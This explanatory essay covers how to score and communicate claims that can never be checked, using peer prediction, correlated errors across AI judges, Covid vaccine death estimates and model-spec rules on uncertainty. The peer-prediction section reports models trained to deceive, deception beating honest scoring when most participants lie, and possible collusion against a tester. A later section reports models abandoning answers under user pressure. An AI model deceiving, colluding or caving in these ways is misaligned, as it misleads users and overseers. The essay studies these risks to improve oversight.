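The people who say yes score higher, even though they are outnumbered, because their answer is more common than the group predicted. This scoring rewards honest answers. For example, an epidemiologist who believes the answer is yes treats her own opinion as a sign that others share it, so she expects people who disagree with her to underestimate how many will say yes. She therefore has reason to say yes even if she expects to be in the minority. Prelec writes that the method "removes all bias in favor of consensus".

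The proof assumes that people start with the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. It also assumes a very large group, and honesty is the best choice only if the others are honest too. Shared background beliefs are doubtful for lockdowns, since political views affect what people think would have happened otherwise and how many others they expect to agree. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many methods proposed since Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

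Even if every assumption holds, the truth serum only rewards people for reporting their opinions honestly. If all 100 epidemiologists had learned from the same flawed model, their honest answers could be wrong, and those who gave the more surprising answer would still score well.

### How much is agreement between AI systems worth?

Scores can motivate people through money or reputation, but they change an AI system only if a developer uses them to train or select it. A simpler way for a tester to use agreement is to ask several companies' models the same question and trust an answer they all give.

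Suppose two AI advisers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right 64/68, or about 94%, of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
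|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.21 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.56 | 86% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

The correlations in the middle rows come from real models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better, using pairs where the preferred response was already known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. With *n* judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information about the average error rate is

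n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, or 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56). Ten judges built from five weaker models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with one another.

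Adding weaker models to the leading ones made the errors more independent. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker ones raised this to 3.8. But on the same questions, a majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven. On a second set of questions, which was harder for the leading models, the mixed group did better.

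### Where models make the same mistakes

Shared errors are common on exam questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

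Models can share more wrong answers than random picking would produce because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how tempting each question's wrong answers were to other models. Pairs among their 38 models still shared more wrong answers than expected. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.17 and the least similar 0.09. Tieman and Markou measured similarity from patterns in the models' writing on unrelated subjects, so a tester could use the same method to choose advisers for an uncheckable question. Nobody has yet shown that a group chosen this way gives better answers.

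A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Agreement between models is much more useful when their wrong answers differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing the answer that different models agreed on worked very well for competition mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible and models seldom give the same one. Shared errors were more common on science questions, and more common still when models had to choose from ten options. Yes-or-no questions are the worst case, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

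Averaging probabilities has the same weakness. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to forecast events on a prediction market. On 94 questions settled after every model's training cut-off, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. A weighted combination, fitted to earlier questions, scored 0.241. It tended to give the largest weights to models whose errors differed from the others', largely regardless of their accuracy. Nine models had negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Like Cooke's weights for experts, these weights can only be set using questions with known answers.

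The correlation between forecasters' errors can exaggerate how alike they are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked their probabilities at random between 0 and 100% would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions, and concludes that the models act as a single source. A correlation so close to 0.75 is weak evidence that the models forecast alike.

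Policy questions are probably more like questions about Colombian law than competition mathematics problems. Models learn about a lockdown or a drug from many of the same studies. If those studies share a bias, as the early ones on hormone therapy did, asking more models won't expose it.

### Training models on one another's answers

A developer can also use mutual scoring to train models, which makes the incentives matter. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps a third model predict someone else's answer. The score is

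ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

Suppose the third model gives another adviser's answer a 20% probability, then raises this to 50% after reading the answer under test. The score is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. A vague answer would score close to zero, and a misleading one could score below zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start from the same beliefs, and an approximate equilibrium if their starting beliefs differ but the group is large and representative enough.

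To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, without using the correct answers. Llama regained most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that computed the scores was about 60 times smaller. Training on the direct verdicts of a much larger AI judge worked less well. The researchers suggest that a weak model can't work out a hard answer alone, so its predictions depend more on whether the answer it reads is honest and informative.

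The correlation between models' scores and their accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Questions about what a policy would have done depend heavily on background knowledge and disputed history, so the success in mathematics may not carry over to them.

Peer prediction can also fail if too many models deceive. In one test with four participants, honest models scored higher when only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. The method resisted deception better when a much smaller model did the scoring. The proofs don't cover models that cooperate to mislead the tester, and copies of the same system could give the same misleading answer without communicating.

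Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and shared errors on a small set of questions with trusted answers before relying on agreement. A tester could do this for parts of the father's case, such as recall of trial results and arithmetic. But two advisers who both assume that dexamethasone harms nobody will agree on a 17% chance that it saved him, and perfect scores on recall and arithmetic wouldn't show that their assumption is true.

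## How should an AI state a claim that will never be resolved?

The daughter can judge the assumption behind a 17% chance that dexamethasone saved her father only if the AI system states it. Wording matters more for such a claim than for a weather forecast, because no later event will correct a false impression. A good answer to an uncheckable question contains:

- a range, and what the range covers
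- the kind of evidence behind it
- the assumption that would change the answer most
- a plain statement that nobody will ever confirm the answer
- related predictions that someone can check

The number of deaths that Covid-19 vaccines prevented is a good test, because two research teams have published very different estimates.

### Fourteen million deaths or one million?

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of transmission to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and reran it without vaccines. Using officially reported Covid-19 deaths, which many countries undercount, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year from 8 December 2020 (95% range 13.7 to 15.9 million). Using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, they estimated 19.8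 million (range 19.1 to 20.4 million).

In July 2025 John Ioannidis, Stefania Boccia and colleagues published a much lower estimate of 2.5 million deaths prevented between 2020 and October 2024, and changing their assumptions one at a time gave a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. Only about 1.1 million of those deaths were prevented before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, a period close to the year that Watson and colleagues studied. The headline estimates of 14.4 and 2.5 million differ by a factor of about six, but the estimates for roughly the same months differ by a factor of about 13.

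The lower estimate comes from a calculation that anyone can follow. For each age group, Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied four numbers:

deaths prevented = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × death rate if infected × vaccine effectiveness against death

For every million people over 70 who lived at home and got vaccinated before Omicron and before catching the virus, the team assumed that 20% would otherwise have caught it by November 2021, that 1.8% of those infected would have died, and that the vaccine prevented 75% of such deaths. The result is 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.018 × 0.75, or 2,700 deaths prevented.

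Watson and colleagues made a very different assumption about how many people would have caught the virus. They assumed the same underlying trend in transmission as in the real 2021, when many governments were lifting restrictions because people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept more restrictions and people would have been more careful. The team did not adjust for this because it is so hard to predict, and they acknowledge that their results depend heavily on that choice.

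This assumption can't explain the whole gap. If the lower estimate for the period before Omicron assumed that every vaccinated person would have caught the virus, rather than 20% of them, it would rise fivefold to about 5.4 million, far below 14.4 million. Watson and colleagues also counted people who escaped infection because others were vaccinated, and deaths avoided because hospitals had more room. But in the version based on excess deaths, direct protection of vaccinated people made up 79% of the total. Ioannidis and colleagues suspect the model used values for the death rate and vaccine effectiveness that were too high.

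Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimated that vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in 12 countries before mid-November 2021, which is more than Ioannidis and colleagues found for the whole world, but that estimate also comes from a model. Watson and colleagues' model could not reproduce the excess deaths in recent waves in Iraq and Sudan, because by then it had too few people left to infect. Some input must have been wrong for those countries. The virus may have been deadlier there than the model assumed, or the figures for excess deaths may have been too high.

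Each published range covers only the uncertainty that remains if the model and its data are sound, so none of them shows how large the disagreement is. The same model produced ranges of 13.7 to 15.9 million and 19.1 to 20.4 million, which don't overlap. An AI system that answers "14.4 million, with a 95% range of 13.7 to 15.9 million" looks careful but leaves out most of the uncertainty.

### How likely, and how well supported?

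A probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose an AI system puts the chance that a new tutoring program will raise scores at 70% because 7 of 10 similar programs did, and another system gives the same figure because 700 of 1,000 did. If the next three programs fail, the first estimate should drop to 7/13, or 54%, and the second only to 69.8%. A user deciding whether to pay for a pilot study needs to know how many programs the estimate is based on.

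Medicine has a standard way of reporting the quality of evidence, called GRADE, which an international working group began developing in 2000. Raters grade their certainty that an estimated effect is close to the true one as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Raters lower the rating if the studies are likely to be biased, disagree with one another, cover different patients or treatments from those in question, or are too small, or if unpublished results seem to be missing. They can raise it, for example when an effect is very large or grows with the dose. Guideline panels then decide separately how strongly to recommend the treatment.

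An effect can be large and likely even when the evidence for its exact size gets a low rating. Covid-19 vaccines very probably prevented more than a million deaths by October 2024, since even the cautious estimate is 2.5 million. The evidence for any particular total is weak because each estimate depends on an assumption about how far the virus would have spread without vaccines. The evidence that vaccination lowered a person's own risk of severe illness is much stronger and includes large randomized trials. An AI system that says it is "moderately confident that vaccines saved millions of lives" combines these separate judgments into one phrase.

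The opposite mistake is to move a probability toward 50% because the evidence is poor. Readers then can't tell whether 50% means that good studies are evenly split or that nobody has studied the question. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this ambiguity by using one scale for how likely a finding is and another for how much confidence the evidence justifies.

GRADE rates evidence about average effects in groups of patients, so it has no rating for whether a drug saved a particular patient. The RECOVERY trial is strong evidence that dexamethasone lowers the death rate among ventilated patients, yet the chance that it saved the father could still be anywhere from 17% to 59%. Stating the strength of the evidence separately from this range prevents readers from taking the wide range as a sign of a weak trial, or the strong trial as a reason for a narrow range.

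### Why reports leave out the uncertainty

Manski wrote in *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019) that "exact predictions of policy outcomes are routine, while expressions of uncertainty are rare". He calls this "incredible certitude" because the assumptions behind the predictions are too poorly supported to justify such confidence.

*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) takes its leading example from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed American laws would cost. In March 2017 the office reported that a bill to repeal parts of Barack Obama's health care law would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the responses of states, employers and insurers were hard to predict, but it gave no range for the number. The economist Alan Auerbach had written in 1996 that, for similar estimates of tax changes, an honest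 figure could often be half or twice the one reported. By that standard, the saving might have been anything from about $170 billion to $670 billion. Congress rejected the bill, so the estimate can never be checked against an actual result.

Manski proposes that the office publish a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible outcomes. If Congress must have a single number, the office could add one from inside that range.

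Economists often defend giving single numbers by saying that their clients want them. Manski recalls a colleague telling him in 1988 that a client needs a single number and can't be given a range. Another defense is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but Manski finds little evidence that this is true in general, since people vary a great deal. He takes more seriously the argument that a single number simplifies decisions and helps people coordinate. But planning for only one possibility can lead to a worse decision if that possibility is wrong.

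He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which researchers start from different assumptions, reach contradictory conclusions, and state them with great confidence. The two vaccine estimates come close to this, although both teams discuss their assumptions at length. An AI system's summary can easily omit that discussion and give only the number.

### A poor answer and a good one

Suppose a user asks an AI system how many deaths Covid-19 vaccines prevented. A poor answer might read:

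> Covid-19 vaccines saved an estimated 19.8 million lives in their first year. The true number could be somewhat higher or lower, but experts agree that vaccines saved tens of millions of lives.

The number comes from one version of one model, and the answer leaves out the model's assumptions. "Somewhat higher or lower" sounds modest but is badly misleading when another team's estimate is a small fraction of this one. The summary of the paper by Watson and colleagues uses the phrase "tens of millions of lives", although neither of their central estimates reaches 20 million.

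A better answer would be:

> Covid vaccines probably prevented millions of deaths. Published estimates for the first year of vaccination run from about 1 million to 20 million worldwide, and the true number could lie outside that range. Strong evidence shows that the vaccines protected people, but the evidence for any total is weak, mainly because we don't know how many people would have caught the virus without them. The highest estimates assume that it would have spread as easily as it did in 2021, when many countries were reopening. The lowest assumes that only a fifth of vaccinated people would have caught it by that November. Nobody can confirm the total, but researchers can check parts of it. If the high estimates are right, stored blood samples should show that most older people caught the virus during 2021 in places with few vaccines and few restrictions.

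This answer includes a description of what its range covers, which matters because readers could otherwise mistake a range of published estimates for an 80% range or a set of bounds. The blood test would check the assumption about infections but not the assumed death rate, so a positive result would support the high estimates without proving them.

A patient who survived Covid-19 on a ventilator might ask, "Did dexamethasone save me?" The answer can be shorter:

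> Dexamethasone may have saved your life. In a large trial, about 71 of every 100 patients on ventilators survived with it, compared with 59 without it. For a typical patient who took the drug and survived, the chance that it made the difference is between 17% and 59%. The chance is 17% if the drug never causes a death in such patients. No test can show whether you would have lived without it, but your doctors can tell you how similar you were to the patients in the trial.

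"Yes, it saved your life" would claim too much, and "that's impossible to know" would leave out what the trial shows. The prediction to check is that new trials in other, similar patients will also find more survivors among those given the drug. The survival rates alone would be enough for a decision about a future illness.

### Do readers trust a range?

Many scientists and officials worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one more on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a figure for British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a numerical range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed,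 or a sentence saying the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

On a seven-point scale, average trust in a number was 4.52 when it was presented without uncertainty, 4.31 with a numerical range and 3.51 with a vague sentence about the uncertainty. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 SD and the sentence by 0.55 SD. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment, and adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" did not measurably reduce their trust.

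Immigration is more divisive than unemployment, but people with positive views of it and people with negative views reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way. That is encouraging for questions about lockdowns and vaccines.

Adding only "estimated" or "around" before a number didn't make people see it as less certain, so a single cautious word does little to convey uncertainty. Readers who saw a range twice as wide as the original also didn't consider the number any more uncertain than readers who saw a range half as wide as the original. An AI system's answer should therefore explain how wide its range is, for example by adding that the highest estimate is almost 20 times the lowest.

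The ranges in these experiments were mostly narrow and described official statistics. No reader saw a range like "1 million to 20 million", which might lower trust much more. Some loss of trust would be appropriate, since people should rely less on a poorly supported number. The experiments measured whether people trusted the numbers, but didn't test whether they trusted well-supported numbers more than poorly supported ones.

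### What users infer from an AI's wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They had 301 Americans read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The readers couldn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.

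The researchers compared the models' own confidence with that of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models and 59% to 60% for the readers, so the models had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

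The team then varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording, as it should. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An AI system that adds several paragraphs about vaccine models may therefore make its estimate seem more reliable than it is, so it should give the range first and keep the explanation short.

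When Steyvers and colleagues selected answers whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers were better at judging whether the answers were correct. But they didn't answer the exam questions more accurately themselves. Few of them knew the subjects, so even when they doubted the model, they had no better answer of their own. A user with an uncheckable question is usually in the same position, so an answer that expresses doubt should also state the alternative assumption.

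In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied how people respond to uncertain advice by giving 404 participants medical questions with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

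All these questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell whether a hedge was justified. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is reliable. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a study in which four language models, like the people they were compared with, tended to overestimate how well they would do. For uncheckable questions, the best an AI system can do is to base its wording on its measured calibration on the most similar checkable ones and to say how similar they are.

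### What developers ask of their models

In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks a model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. OpenAI also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

A developer can't apply that ranking to answers about how many deaths vaccines prevented, because nobody can tell which answers are right. The developer can still check whether the stated confidence is warranted.

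The rules differ in how easily a user can change them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version treats "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions" as guidelines and gives the rules against lying and flattery a higher rank. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adjust guidelines to suit the context, but should depart from truthfulness only on an explicit instruction. So a user who is plainly in a hurry might reasonably get a shorter caveat, but impatience alone would not justify claiming that vaccines saved exactly 19.8 million lives.

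Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. That rule would count against an AI system that answered the vaccine question only with "experts disagree".

Finding out whether models follow these rules is harder. OpenAI tested its models on scenarios covering the whole Model Spec and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A model could score 87% overall and still handle uncertainty badly. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers report results for each behavior separately, and gives "Express uncertainty" as an example.

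In independent tests of older language models, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the models seldom expressed uncertainty unless asked. When the models did state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The team found a likely cause in the data that developers use to train models on human preferences, where people tended to prefer answers without expressions of uncertainty. Training on such preferences would teach a model not to express uncertainty.

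Users can also pressure a model into changing its answer. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues had ten models answer questions and then challenged them with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Those models are several generations old. The experiment also tested pressure to change an answer, whereas a user who writes "stop hedging and give me a number" wants the model to drop its range.

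A tester could measure the effect of that demand on checkable questions. She asks a model for 80% ranges on trials whose results aren't yet public, then insists on a firmer answer without giving new information, and records the ranges again. If 80% of the results fall within the first ranges but only 50% fall within the second, the pressure has made the model overconfident. A model can pass the test and still give the user a number, along with the assumption that produces it, such as "about 14 million if the virus had spread as easily as it did in 2021, or about 1 million if only a fifth of vaccinated people would have caught it".

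### Is a wide range any use?

A range as wide as 1 million to 20 million can still help someone make a decision if the number at which they would choose differently falls outside that range.

Suppose a health ministry in a new pandemic expects vaccines to work about as well as they did against Covid-19, and each dose costs $20 to buy and give. Watson and colleagues report that vaccines prevented about 26 deaths per 10,000 doses based on reported deaths, or 36 based on excess deaths. HealthDay (2025) gives the figure from the study by Ioannidis and colleagues as one death prevented per 5,400 doses.

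| Estimate | Doses per death prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, excess deaths | 280 | $5,600 |
| Watson and colleagues, reported deaths | 385 | $7,700 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 5,400 | $108,000 |

Economists estimate the value of preventing a death from what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports a worldwide average of $1.3 million. At that value, vaccination is worth its cost if preventing a death takes fewer than 65,000 doses. Every estimate in the table is far below 65,000, so the ministry should vaccinate, and an AI system could say so without deciding which team is right.

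The decision can change if the ministry has a limited budget and another use for it. Suppose a malaria program would prevent one death for every $50,000 spent. Vaccines are then the better choice if they prevent a death with fewer than 2,500 doses, which falls between the two teams' estimates. The AI system should tell the ministry that its choice depends on how many people would catch the virus without vaccines, and that this is the number to study first.

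Even then, one wrong choice may be worse than the other. With $10 million, the malaria program would prevent 200 deaths. Vaccines would prevent about 1,300 if Watson and colleagues' lower estimate is right, and 93 if Ioannidis and colleagues are right. Wrongly choosing malaria would lead to about 1,100 more deaths than choosing vaccines, while wrongly choosing vaccines would lead to about 107 more than choosing malaria. If the ministry has to pick one and wants to limit the harm from a wrong choice, it should pick vaccines.

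An overall average can also hide groups for whom the answer differs. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that only 0.01% of the deaths prevented, or about 250, were among people under 20. If that group received a tenth of all doses, preventing one death took about 5.4 million doses and cost $108 million. Even if the true benefit were 13 times as large, the cost would be about $8 million per death prevented, well above $1.3 million. The case for vaccinating children would therefore have to rest on other benefits, such as preventing serious illness or protecting the people around them.

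The answer also changes over time, because most people now have some immunity. *Nationwide estimates of SARS‐CoV‐2 infection fatality rates and numbers needed to vaccinate* (Riedmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) calls it unclear whether vaccination against Covid-19 is still justified, and for whom. It uses Austrian death rates from 2024 to calculate how many people must be vaccinated to prevent one death. An AI system advising a healthy 20-year-old about a booster needs figures like these for the right age and year, because the millions of deaths that vaccines prevented in 2021 are very weak evidence about that choice.
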